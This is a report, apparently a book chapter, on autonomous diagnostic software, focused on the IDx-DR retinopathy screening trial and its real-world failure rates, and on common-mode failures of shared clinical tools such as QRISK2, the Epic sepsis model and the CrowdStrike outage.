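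The FDA considered missed cases the main risk. It accepted this risk partly because the software was accurate and partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings give further chances to find it. It also noted that patients should still see an eye specialist as usual for other conditions, and that the specialist would find some of the missed cases. Later screenings and specialist visits thus provide the check on errors that a clinician's review provides for other tools.

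The annual visit to a specialist is the weaker of these safeguards, because clinics may use the software to replace it. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes this arrangement, in which the system examines patients in place of a referral and they see an eye care provider only if the result is abnormal. If the woman treats her negative result as this year's eye examination, she loses the appointment at which a specialist might have corrected it.

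That appointment could also reveal diseases the software was not built to find. In the trial, 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, had a negative result, as did 13 of 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. These numbers are small, and the trial was not designed to measure other diseases.

### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at 10 American primary care sites between January and July 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, a previous diagnosis of serious retinal disease, or past laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina. Partway through, the researchers began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed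 enough cases of retinopathy to measure sensitivity.

The study compared the software's results with a demanding reference standard. After the software had produced its result, a certified photographer dilated each patient's pupils and took three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images. The photographer also made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. At a reading centre in Wisconsin, three experienced readers who did not know the software's result graded the photographs by majority vote. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye had macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) or more than mild retinopathy.

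| | Patients | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Imageability | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

Imageability is the share of patients for whom the software could give a result. The sensitivity and specificity estimates differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model, which also corrects the specificity for the extra patients with poor blood sugar control.

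As the trial's abstract says, the estimates exceeded targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the statistical tests compared them with lower figures, 75% and 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity begins at 81.8%, so the trial is strong evidence that the software finds more than three-quarters of cases in such patients, though the true figure may not be above 85%.

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed the procedures. The reading centre could not grade 40 of them, and the software gave no result for another 33, which left 819. If the software had been wrong about all 40 ungraded patients, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%. Ten of the 33 people without a result had the disease, so a failed test is itself a good reason to send someone to a specialist.

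The severity of the missed cases matters as much as their number. The software flagged everyone whose retinopathy was worse than the lowest grade that counted as more than mild, including all 16 people with proliferative disease, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. Of the 25 patients it missed, 24 were at that lowest grade and one had significant macular oedema that the readers could see in the photographs. Most of the missed patients therefore did not need urgent care. The OCT scans were less reassuring, because they showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, 3 of whom had received a negative result from the software.

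IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. To guard against interference, an independent firm locked the software before the trial and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

### The patients nobody looks at again

In an invented example, clinics use the software to screen 1,000 people, 200 of whom have more than mild retinopathy. At the sensitivity and specificity found in the trial, the results would be:

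| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 174 | 74 | 248 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 26 | 726 | 752 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

An eye specialist examines the 248 people with positive results, if they keep their appointments. The 74 false alarms cause those patients some worry and a trip, but the specialist will catch the software's error before anyone treats a healthy eye.

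No clinician looks at the photographs of the other 752. A negative result is right about 96.6% of the time, partly because 80% of everyone screened was healthy to begin with. About one in 29 of the people the clinic tells to come back in a year already has the disease. They feel well, their records show a completed examination, and nothing prompts anyone to look again before next year's screening.

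Next year's screening will find more of the 26 if its errors are independent of this year's. The software misses 12.8% of cases. If it were equally likely to miss anyone with the disease, it would miss about 3 of the 26 again, and a third screening would probably find those. But if the software missed the disease this year because of some feature of a person's eye, it may miss it next year for the same reason.

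Some missed cases are likely to be missed again the next year. The photographs cover less than half the area of the trial's reference photographs, so if a patient's only damage lies outside the smaller area, next year's photographs will leave it out too. Swelling of the macula that has left no visible deposits will also be hard to detect each year, because the photographs are flat.

FDA's decision describes a consistency test of the software in which operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. For 23 of them, every usable set of photographs gave the same result. Consistency is desirable in a measuring instrument, but it means that repeating the test on the same day would rarely detect disease that the first test missed. These results are weaker evidence about a test a year later, when the retina may have changed.

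The software found everyone with more advanced retinopathy in the trial, so it should detect many of the people it misses at an early stage once their disease progresses. The danger is greatest for people whose disease progresses in a way that the photographs do not capture, or reaches a dangerous stage within the year.

Repeat screening also works only for patients who return. If a share *a* of the missed patients return, and the software misses a share *r* of those again, 26 × (1 − *a*(1 − *r*)) remain undetected after the second screening. *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* reports that 36% of Danish patients with type 2 diabetes did not attend within their recommended interval in 2023, which suggests trying 64% for *a*. The table does not account for disease progression.

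| Share of returning patients whom the software misses again | Still undetected if everyone returns | Still undetected if 64% return |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% (independent errors) | 3 | 11 |
| 50% | 13 | 18 |
| 80% | 21 | 23 |

With independent errors and Danish attendance, 11 of the 26 would remain undetected, almost as many as if everyone returned and the software missed half of them again. Poor attendance and repeated errors together would leave more undetected than either alone. The Danish figures come from ordinary screening by eye specialists, and people who have just had a negative result could be more or less likely to return.

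A Danish registry study cited in the same paper found that 26.6% of patients had no recorded screening between 2013 and 2018, so "rescreen in 12 months" is not a buffer for them.

### Accuracy and failed photographs in ordinary use

The largest recent test of IDx-DR outside a trial took place at a specialised diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) compared IDx-DR with an ophthalmologist's examination through dilated pupils in 1,716 patients. Only two-thirds of the patients received a result from the software. Staff took the photographs without eye drops. They could not photograph 98 patients and had incomplete sets for 35 more, and the software rejected the photographs of another 438 (25.5%).

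Among patients who received a result, sensitivity was 90.2% and specificity 83.0%. Sensitivity falls to 52.7% if patients without a result are counted as missed. Of the hospital's 313 patients with more than mild retinopathy, the software found 165, gave 18 a wrong negative result, and gave 130 no result. A clinic that refers everyone without a result to a specialist, as the US labelling allows, would miss 18 of these patients, two of them with severe disease. If it sent everyone without a result home instead, it would miss 148.

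Referring patients whose photographs fail takes up much of the capacity the software was supposed to free. Poschkamp and colleagues calculate that 900 of the 1,716 patients would still need to see an ophthalmologist, a reduction of 47.5%. If appointments are scarce, a clinic may be tempted to tell patients with failed photographs to try again next time. Postponing these patients is a poor choice because about 23% of them had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 16% of those who received a result.

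Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, looked more closely at why photographs failed. They studied 875 patients at the same hospital over an overlapping period, so their results do not independently confirm the others. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of patients, and the software could not analyse the photographs of another 26.1%. Small pupils were a major cause, and the software gave a result for only 32% of patients whose smaller pupil was under 3 millimetres across. Cataracts and age also made failure more likely. Of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no usable set of photographs.

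Practice helped. On a medical student's first day of taking photographs, the software could not analyse 46.9% of the patients' images. By the fourth day it could analyse them all, but after a break of 196 days the failure rate had risen to 18.8%. These figures come from one person, but a clinic that screens a few patients a month may never get the benefit of practice.

The German results look much worse than the trial's imageability of 96.1%, but the procedures differed. Staff at Karlsburg never used eye drops, and in the study by Hunfeld and colleagues they could not retake photographs once the software had rejected them. The trial allowed both. According to FDA's 2022 clearance of a later version, also reproduced by Innolitics, the original software could analyse the first set of photographs, taken before any retakes or drops, for only 62.7% of patients in the trial. That is close to the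 63.4% who received a result in the study by Hunfeld and colleagues. The trial's high figure therefore depended on the whole procedure, and a clinic that skips the drops to save time should not expect to match it.

The later version gave similar results, with a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. The company tested it on photographs from the same trial, so the results could confirm that the update had not made the system less accurate, but they added no evidence about other patients.

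Estimates from elsewhere vary widely. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* of diabetic retinopathy, a review, a Dutch study found a sensitivity of 91% when specialists graded the images by one set of criteria and 68% when they used another. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports that IDx-DR identified 141 of the 142 patients who needed referral, but it classified 332 of all 758 patients as needing it. These figures exclude 84 patients whose photographs IDx-DR rejected as inadequate.

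Having a clinician check the negative results may help less than one would expect. Ophthalmologists at Karlsburg who read the photographs found 78.2% of the cases of more than mild retinopathy in patients whose images they could interpret, a smaller share than the software found in a slightly different group. They raised very few false alarms. Hunfeld and colleagues found that the software rated the disease as milder than the dilated examination did in 4.8% of patients, but milder than an ophthalmologist reading the same photographs did in only 0.9%. This suggests that most of the underestimates involved damage that people could not see in the photographs either. A clinician rereading the same images would therefore tend to miss the same damage as the software, whereas an examination through dilated pupils supplies new information.

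Karlsburg's patients differed from the people for whom the FDA authorised the system. They were in hospital for their diabetes, about half had type 1, some were children and some had already had laser treatment. The failure rates may therefore be higher than an ordinary clinic would see, though ordinary clinics also see many older patients with small pupils and cataracts.

Poschkamp and colleagues also ran a rival program, RetCAD, which gives a continuous score instead of a category. At the manufacturer's setting, it missed 80 patients with more than mild disease. When they lowered the referral threshold to suit the hospital, it missed 15, but the number of patients to refer rose from 369 to 766. A hospital with spare specialist appointments can use a lower threshold so that fewer patients go without seeing a clinician. They chose and tested the threshold on the same patients, so it may perform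 less well on new ones.

### From a positive result to treatment

A positive result protects a patient's sight only if they see a specialist. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested this in a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21, younger than the patients for whom the FDA had authorised the software. One group had their eyes examined by the software during an ordinary diabetes appointment. The others were referred to an eye care provider and given education about why it mattered.

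Everyone in the software group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the others within six months. This is not surprising, because the software group could complete it without going anywhere else. The follow-up result is more informative. Of 25 people with a positive result, 16 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months.

Patients in the group that received only a referral made 18 visits to a specialist, and none of those patients had retinopathy. The software directed visits to people more likely to need them, but a retina specialist's review of the images put its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 people it flagged had no disease. One of the researchers, Abràmoff, had ties to the company.

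Follow-up is often poorer. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined six studies, including this trial, and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after screening with AI as under the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate this evidence as low-certainty because the effect varied greatly in size between studies and less favourable results may have gone unpublished. Two of the studies added text reminders or scheduling calls to the AI screening, which may explain part of their improvement. In an American programme that used IDx-DR without eye drops, 35.5% of referred patients attended the university's eye clinic within 90 days, up from 12.0% when people graded the photographs remotely. The software could not grade 35% of that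 programme's images.

A trial in Rwanda, using different software, isolated one reason for the improvement. All the patients had AI screening and needed referral, but some learned the result at once and others three to five days later. Of those told at once, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those told later. Speed usually tightens coupling, but here a quick result gets more people to the specialist, who can catch a false alarm, and a few days' delay would add no check on the cases the software missed.

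All of these studies count visits after a referral, but none measures whether patients return for another screening after a negative result. A patient whose disease was missed depends on that return visit.

### When the alternative is no examination

The best argument for IDx-DR is that many people with diabetes do not have their eyes examined. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites research in which 50–60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had an annual eye examination, and only 30–40% in smaller health systems and low-income city populations. An FDA official made the same point when the agency authorised the system, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

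The device can be a clear improvement for a patient who would otherwise have no examination. A missed case leaves her worse off only if the negative result reassures her, for example if she then ignores blurred vision or cancels an appointment she would have kept. For a patient who sees a good specialist every year, replacing that visit with the software can add a small risk of a missed case in return for convenience.

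The access argument depends on how many of the people flagged by the software go on to see a specialist. In the invented group of 1,000, if the clinic refers everyone to a specialist, half attend, and the specialist finds every case among them, 100 of the 200 people with the disease receive a diagnosis. If the software screens everyone instead, it flags 174 of the 200. If 64% of those 174 then see a specialist, as in the trial by Wolf and colleagues, 111 receive specialist care, slightly more than with referral alone. At 35.5%, the rate in the American programme, only 62 do.

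The software brings more people with the disease to a specialist if the share who follow up a positive result is greater than the share who would have attended anyway divided by the software's sensitivity. If half would have attended anyway, follow-up must exceed 0.5/0.872, or about 57%. If only 30% would have attended, it must exceed about 34%, and even the American programme's follow-up rate would be just high enough.

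This comparison slightly understates the software's benefit, because specialists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by a similar standard. Screening also produces a list of people who probably have the disease, which a general referral does not. If 64% of the 248 flagged patients attend, the clinic can telephone the other 89, most of whom have the disease. If half of all its patients ignore a general referral, the clinic cannot tell which of those 500 to call first.

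### Who answers for a wrong result

If no clinician interprets the photographs, it is hard to hold the family doctor responsible for the interpretation. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the manufacturer assumes contractual liability in place of the clinician, and calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It also gives the manufacturer's count of more than 1,000 clinics using the system.

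The arrangement puts the cost of an error on the organisation best able to improve the software. It also removes a reason for doctors to second-guess results they are not trained to judge. But a promise to pay is not a buffer in Perrow's sense, because it takes effect after the harm and gives nobody more time to prevent it.

The manufacturer's promise may also be hard to use. A patient who loses sight three years after a negative result has to discover that the result was wrong at the time, rather than that the disease developed later. A specialist would have to reread the original photographs, if they can be found, and the damage may not have been visible in them. If the clinic failed to send a referral or to call the patient back after a year, the promise might not apply, because the labelling assigns those tasks to the clinic.

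The company also learns about false alarms more easily than missed cases. Specialists examine the patients the software refers, so they can identify false alarms within weeks. A missed case comes to light only if the patient later sees a specialist and someone connects the diagnosis with the earlier result. Liability gives the company a reason to reduce misses, but the company cannot count them unless someone looks for them.

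### Other systems that act alone

Several other autonomous systems do the same job as IDx-DR, including EyeArt, which FDA cleared in 2020. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of another, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Many of these researchers work for its manufacturer. The products compete on accuracy and ease of use, but with any of them, a patient who gets a false negative depends on the disease progressing slowly and on a return visit.

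The Spanish program NaIA-RD shows that a health service can choose how much to delegate to software. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, in a study of over 42,000 patients, the program began as an aid to general practitioners who were already reading retinal photographs. Their sensitivity rose while their specificity remained high. Used autonomously, the program would have cut clinicians' workload to less than a quarter without missing any sight-threatening cases. A service that starts with doctors reading every image can measure what the software misses before letting it read images alone.

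Outside eye care, tasks being considered for autonomous software include ruling out skin cancer, reporting normal chest X-rays and renewing prescriptions. Whether software may do any of these without a clinician depends on the country and the product, so a buyer needs to check with the regulator. The table lists the buffers that would remain if software did each task alone.

| | Diabetic eye screening | Skin-lesion rule-out | Normal chest X-rays | Prescription renewal |
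|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software decides alone | The patient needs no referral | The lesion is harmless | The X-ray needs no radiologist | The patient can continue the drug |
| Who handles the other cases | Eye specialist | Dermatologist | Radiologist | Prescribing doctor |
| What could reveal a wrong clearance | Next year's screening | The patient sees the lesion change | The doctor who ordered the X-ray is still treating the patient | A pharmacist or the patient questions the drug |
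| Main weakness | No symptoms until late | Often no planned repeat | Often no planned repeat | Harm can start within days |

A patient whose mole the software wrongly clears can see the mole and go back if it grows or bleeds, unlike a patient with missed retinopathy. This buffer is fortuitous, in Perrow's term, and is weakest for a lesion on the back or for someone who trusts the result too much. A dangerous melanoma can also spread within months, while early retinopathy usually leaves years to catch the error. Advising patients to return if the lesion changes, or taking a second photograph after three months, would make the buffer partly a designed one.

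When software misses an abnormality on a chest X-ray, the consequences depend on why the doctor ordered the X-ray. If the patient has had a cough for six weeks, the doctor still has a reason to order a more detailed scan. If the X-ray was routine before an operation, nobody may think about the lungs again, and a small tumour could go unnoticed until it causes symptoms. The same error is loosely coupled for the first patient and much less so for the second.

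Prescription renewal differs from the other three because a wrong clearance leads to an action. Once the software approves a renewal, the pharmacy can supply the drug the same day. There is some protection against a wrong dose or a mistaken drug, because a doctor originally chose the drug, the patient has usually taken it without trouble, and a pharmacist may notice a conflict with another medicine. These safeguards offer less protection if the patient's health has changed. Suppose her kidneys have deteriorated since her last blood test, so that her usual dose is now too high. The order looks the same as last year's to both her and the pharmacist, and with automatic renewal she no longer needs the appointment at which a doctor might have repeated the test.

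## Checking for shared faults: one tool in many hospitals

Even if a hospital can contain a tool's errors among its own patients, hundreds of other hospitals may have the same errors. This is probably the strongest objection to the claim that decision support is loosely coupled. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake about the same kind of patient wherever they run, while different clinicians make partly different mistakes.

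### Why copies of one tool fail together

Suppose one radiologist in ten overlooks a faint sign on a scan, and the patient takes the scan to a second hospital. If the two radiologists' errors are unrelated, both will miss the sign in only one patient in a hundred. If both hospitals rely on the same software, and it cannot detect that sign, the second opinion adds nothing. The third premise of the loose-coupling argument depends on alternatives such as an independent second opinion, which sharing the tool has removed.

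Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault disables or misleads several parts at once because they depend on the same thing. Perrow's table in *Accidents, Normal* lists "common-mode connections" as a feature of complex systems. The counterpart in linear systems is a dedicated connection, which serves only one part. The half of the table about coupling does not list common-mode connections, so showing that a shared model makes anything tightly coupled requires a further argument.

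Computer scientists and philosophers call this danger "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop and can lose everything to one pest. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled the idea mathematically in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises it, when institutions use the same model, their errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears. The institutions may not realise that they share anything. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research suggesting that systems from different organisations can fail the same people if they use the same underlying model or training data. A hospital could buy a triage tool from one company and a discharge tool from another and find that both use the same language model.

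Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) uses hiring as its main example. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Some medical resources are limited in the same way, such as a programme with room for 500 patients, but the number of diagnoses is not. Doctors can offer a statin to everyone whose risk is above a threshold, so a fault that lowers scores everywhere reduces the number of people treated. Hedden and Raghavan concede that with a fixed threshold, a person has a better chance of being accepted somewhere if firms use different algorithms. They set that case aside because it would require extra jobs. Fixed thresholds are the usual case in medicine, so this part of the objection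 still applies there.

Copies of the same model can perform differently in different hospitals. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that Epic had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, but the accuracy of its models varied so much across 34 sites that researchers recommended testing them locally. Hospitals have different patients, record data differently and choose their own thresholds. A wrong drug code in the vendor's master list would affect every hospital, but a badly set threshold would affect only the hospital that chose it.

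### How a small fault adds up

In a hypothetical example, 200 hospitals each use the same tool to score 500 patients a week. The tool is normally wrong about 5% of patients. An update introduces a fault that raises the error rate to 5.5%.

| | One hospital | All 200 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a week | 500 | 100,000 |
| Usual wrong results a week | 25 | 5,000 |
| Extra wrong results a week | 2.5 | 500 |
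| Extra wrong results after 20 weeks | 50 | 10,000 |
| Typical chance variation in a week | About 5 | About 70 |

The last row is the standard deviation, which measures how far the weekly count varies from its average by chance alone. For *n* patients and an error rate *p*, it is √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

A single hospital would have almost no chance of noticing the fault in its first week, because 2.5 extra errors are only half the usual chance variation. The extra errors would take about 16 weeks to reach twice the chance variation, a common rule of thumb for taking a change seriously. By then the hospitals together would have 8,000 extra wrong results. If they pooled their counts, the 500 extra errors in the first week would be about seven times the chance variation and very hard to miss. All of this assumes that someone knows which results are wrong, but hospitals seldom do within a week.

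Using ten different products, each in 20 hospitals, would limit the damage from one fault to 1,000 wrong results in 20 weeks. But ten products can also develop ten faults. Suppose each product has a 10% chance of such a fault in any year, and every fault lasts 20 weeks. Either arrangement would then produce an average of 1,000 extra wrong results a year. With one shared product, about one year in ten would have 10,000 and the rest would have none. With ten products, most years would have a smaller fault somewhere. In this example, sharing a product doesn't increase the average number of errors, but a fault in it causes ten times as many errors as a fault in one of ten products, and patients can't avoid it by going to another of these hospitals.

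### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

QRISK2 is a ten-year risk score for heart attack and stroke that English general practitioners (GPs) use when deciding who should take a statin. The company TPP built the calculator into SystmOne, a record system that about 2,600 practices used. In 2016 it emerged that the built-in version had been giving some patients wrong scores since 2009.

The formula was sound, and TPP blamed problems with clinical codes, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). Some codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and more errors arose in translating QRISK2's codes into the different set that SystmOne used. The calculator could therefore leave out a diagnosis that the GP could see in the record.

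*In full*, Geddes's letter from NHS England to the affected practices, explains that the scores were wrong only when the calculator filled itself in from the patient's record. Throughout, GPs could get the right score by clearing the form and typing in the details, or by using the online version. But automatic filling saves time, and few GPs would have had a reason to repeat the calculation by hand.

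TPP identified the coding errors in April 2016. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that pop-up messages had already been warning GPs of possible inaccuracy for some months. On 29 April, GPs received lists of patients whose scores might be wrong. The tool stayed in use until May, when TPP disabled it on the orders of the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). By 9 June, the agency had confirmed that TPP had fixed the tool (MHRA, 2016).

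Estimates of the number of patients affected grew during those weeks. Practice Index's *software glitch raises statin doubts* gave an early figure of about 50,000, or 20 in each of 2,500 practices. TPP later gave a figure of 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each practice. The first lists covered only scores since October 2015, which probably explains much of the difference. Early on, the regulator thought 35% of practices could have been affected, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016).

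For most of these patients the error was small. It mattered when it moved someone across the treatment threshold, which was a ten-year risk of 20% until 2014 and 10% afterwards. TPP said that in most cases treatment would not have changed, and the regulator called the overall risk low. Neither said how many heart attacks or strokes occurred among patients who should have had a statin and didn't.

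Having one shared system made the repair much easier. TPP could recalculate scores centrally and give every practice a list of affected patients, which nobody could have done if 2,600 practices had each made their own arithmetic mistakes. NHS England asked GPs to start with people who were not on statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. It also arranged for a national body to trace patients who had moved to practices with other software.

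However, the repair could not fully undo the error. The new scores used current data, so a patient's score might have risen because of the correction or because the patient was now seven years older. Some people who had been taking a statin now scored below 10%, but the drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could tell what they would have scored without it. NHS England suggested that these patients could continue the statin, or stop and have their risk checked every year.

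In any single practice, all three premises of the argument for loose coupling held for QRISK2. But 100 wrong scores per practice over seven years is little more than one a month. Most of those scores were wrong by small amounts, and patients with heart attacks would not have seemed unusual.

### One model under the same strain

A single event can also cause trouble at several hospitals at once by changing the patients whom a shared model scores. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the original Epic sepsis model at four health systems before and after each system's first Covid-19 patient, using the same threshold throughout.

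| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which accounts for part of the change. If only patients without alerts had been missing, the share would have risen to about 14%. But the number of alerts also grew by 43%, and two weeks later it had reached 1,504 a day. This surge led the University of Michigan to pause its alerts.

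Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were correct, so the study is not evidence that the model was making the same error everywhere. Covid-19 patients were often gravely ill, and their higher scores may have been accurate. But even a correct alert could prompt an unsuitable response, because hospitals had designed their procedures mainly for bacterial sepsis, and Covid-19 is a viral disease. The change also differed between hospitals. Larger hospitals generally had more patients with alerts, while the smaller ones varied.

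Even if every alert was correct, hospitals are less loosely coupled when their alerts rise at the same time. A hospital with too many alerts on an ordinary day might borrow nurses from a neighbour, but in spring 2020 the neighbour could have had the same model, the same new disease and the same surge. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, observes in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

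### A shared assumption in competing products

Buying from different vendors doesn't help if the vendors all make the same choice. The best-documented example is the model that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, as shown by signs of uncontrolled disease. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

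Here Hedden and Raghavan's argument about a fixed number of jobs does apply. The error gave many of the places to people who needed them less, without necessarily reducing the number of people who got help. Patients also could not easily avoid the error by changing hospital or insurer. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the product as typical of an approach used across the industry. According to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the product covered about 70 million American patients a year, and products of this kind covered an estimated 150 to 200 million.

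The researchers found this error by comparing scores with a separate measure of health across many patients. Complaints would have been a poor way to find it, because a patient who is not offered extra help seldom knows that the programme exists, and a nurse at one hospital sees too few patients to detect a pattern.

### When the software stops everywhere

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update of its security software, Falcon, to millions of Windows computers at once. The update made them crash, and in most cases someone had to repair each machine in person. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that day that some hospitals had noticed little or nothing, while others were delaying, diverting or cancelling procedures.

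The best measurements come from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which used external scans of hospitals' internet connections that were already running to detect ransomware. The scans found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%). One type of data connection failed 128 times on the day of the outage, compared with an average of 6 times a day in the previous two weeks. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were used directly in patient care, including systems for viewing medical images, monitoring unborn babies and reading medical records. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48 hours.

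Tully and colleagues measured computer failures but did not measure injuries or deaths, and they could not see whether staff had found a way round a failed service. They also studied only organisations that used Epic's records. Still, the outage shows that clinical tools from different makers can fail together because of a non-medical product.

A later outage in Singapore shows how a shared dependency can stop a backup from working. On 13 October 2026, all three of the country's public healthcare groups lost services for about nine and a half hours. The Straits Times' *Missed security update led to 9 1⁄2 hours public healthcare service outage* reports a minister's explanation to Parliament. A contractor had failed to update the domain name system, which computers use like an address book to find one another. Both of the health service's data centres relied on this system, so switching from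 one to the other would not have helped.

Staff rescheduled about 4,000 appointments, and some patients waited up to two hours. The minister said there were no reported incidents affecting patient safety. The Business Times' *Singapore healthcare system outage* quotes one of the groups saying that emergency care, surgery and scans continued under its downtime procedures, with extra staff and volunteers. That day, the hospitals were loosely coupled to the failed services because people could do much of the work another way. Ng's *Two tech outages in a month are a warning for Singapore’s hospitals* argues that manual fallbacks will not be enough as hospitals rely more on clinical AI. A second AI system would be a better backup only if it did not use the same network, address book or underlying model.

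### Which of these is tight coupling

Only some of these failures "spread", though people often describe all of them that way. An error can occur in many places at once because those places share a fault, it can travel from one place to another, or many places can lose a service together. Tight coupling means "no slack or buffer or give between two items", a phrase that *when accidents are normal* quotes from Perrow's book. If the items are hospitals, a useful test is whether isolating one would have protected the others.

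| | Same error in many places | Error that travels | Simultaneous loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | QRISK2 | A virus moving between hospital networks | CrowdStrike outage |
| What connects the hospitals | A shared fault | A direct link | A shared supplier |
| Would isolating one hospital protect the others? | No | Yes | No |
| When staff notice | Perhaps after years | Often when systems fail | At once |
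| Tight coupling between hospitals? | No | Yes, if nothing stops it in time | No |

An error that spreads is the clearest case of tight coupling. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, Perrow recalls noticing how tight connections let small local failures cascade through an organisation and bring it down. WannaCry, the virus that hit British hospitals in 2017, fits this description. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found that an attack on one hospital can also disrupt nearby emergency departments when ambulances divert patients to them.

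With QRISK2, a wrong score in Leeds did not cause a wrong score in Norwich, and closing the Leeds practice would not have helped anyone in Norwich. The practices shared a common-mode connection, which Perrow counts as complexity. A small part of the error did spread between practices, because patients who changed practices could take an old score with them, but this happened slowly and the NHS could trace those patients.

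This does not fully answer the objection, because a hospital is also connected to its supplier. CrowdStrike's update reached computers almost immediately, before the hospitals could try it on one machine. The hospitals were tightly coupled to their supplier, though not to each other. Williams and Yampolskiy make the general point that centralisation reduces complexity but increases coupling. One shared tool is easier to understand than fifty local ones, but a mistake by its maker can reach every user at once. Tamuz and Harrison worried about rare errors spreading quickly through one hospital's ordering system, and a vendor's update can spread an error just as quickly through hundreds of hospitals.

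Whether the mistake then harms patients depends on the buffers at each hospital. Faulty updates to a statin calculator and an infusion pump might arrive equally fast, but only the statin error leaves doctors months to correct it. A shared fault can therefore combine tight coupling between the vendor and the hospitals with loose coupling between the hospitals and their patients. With QRISK2, the coupling to patients was loose, and the coupling to the vendor may have been tight whenever TPP distributed a new version.

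### Whether anyone finds the fault in time

Defenders of the loose-coupling view can reasonably argue that slow, scattered harm leaves time to find the fault and reverse it, and that a shared system makes both easier. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because outcomes follow directly from it rather than from the interaction of many algorithms. The QRISK2 repair supports their point about removal. TPP corrected the calculator for every practice about two months after identifying the errors, and the software that had produced the wrong scores also produced the list of patients to check.

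The evidence on detection is much less favourable. The calculator in SystmOne gave some patients wrong scores for about seven years before TPP identified the coding errors. It stayed in use for months after pop-up messages began to warn of possible inaccuracy, and Pulse reports that the regulator planned to investigate whether it should have. When harm is scattered, staff have more time to respond but lack the signs that would prompt them to act. By contrast, staff noticed the CrowdStrike outage at once, and most services were back within hours.

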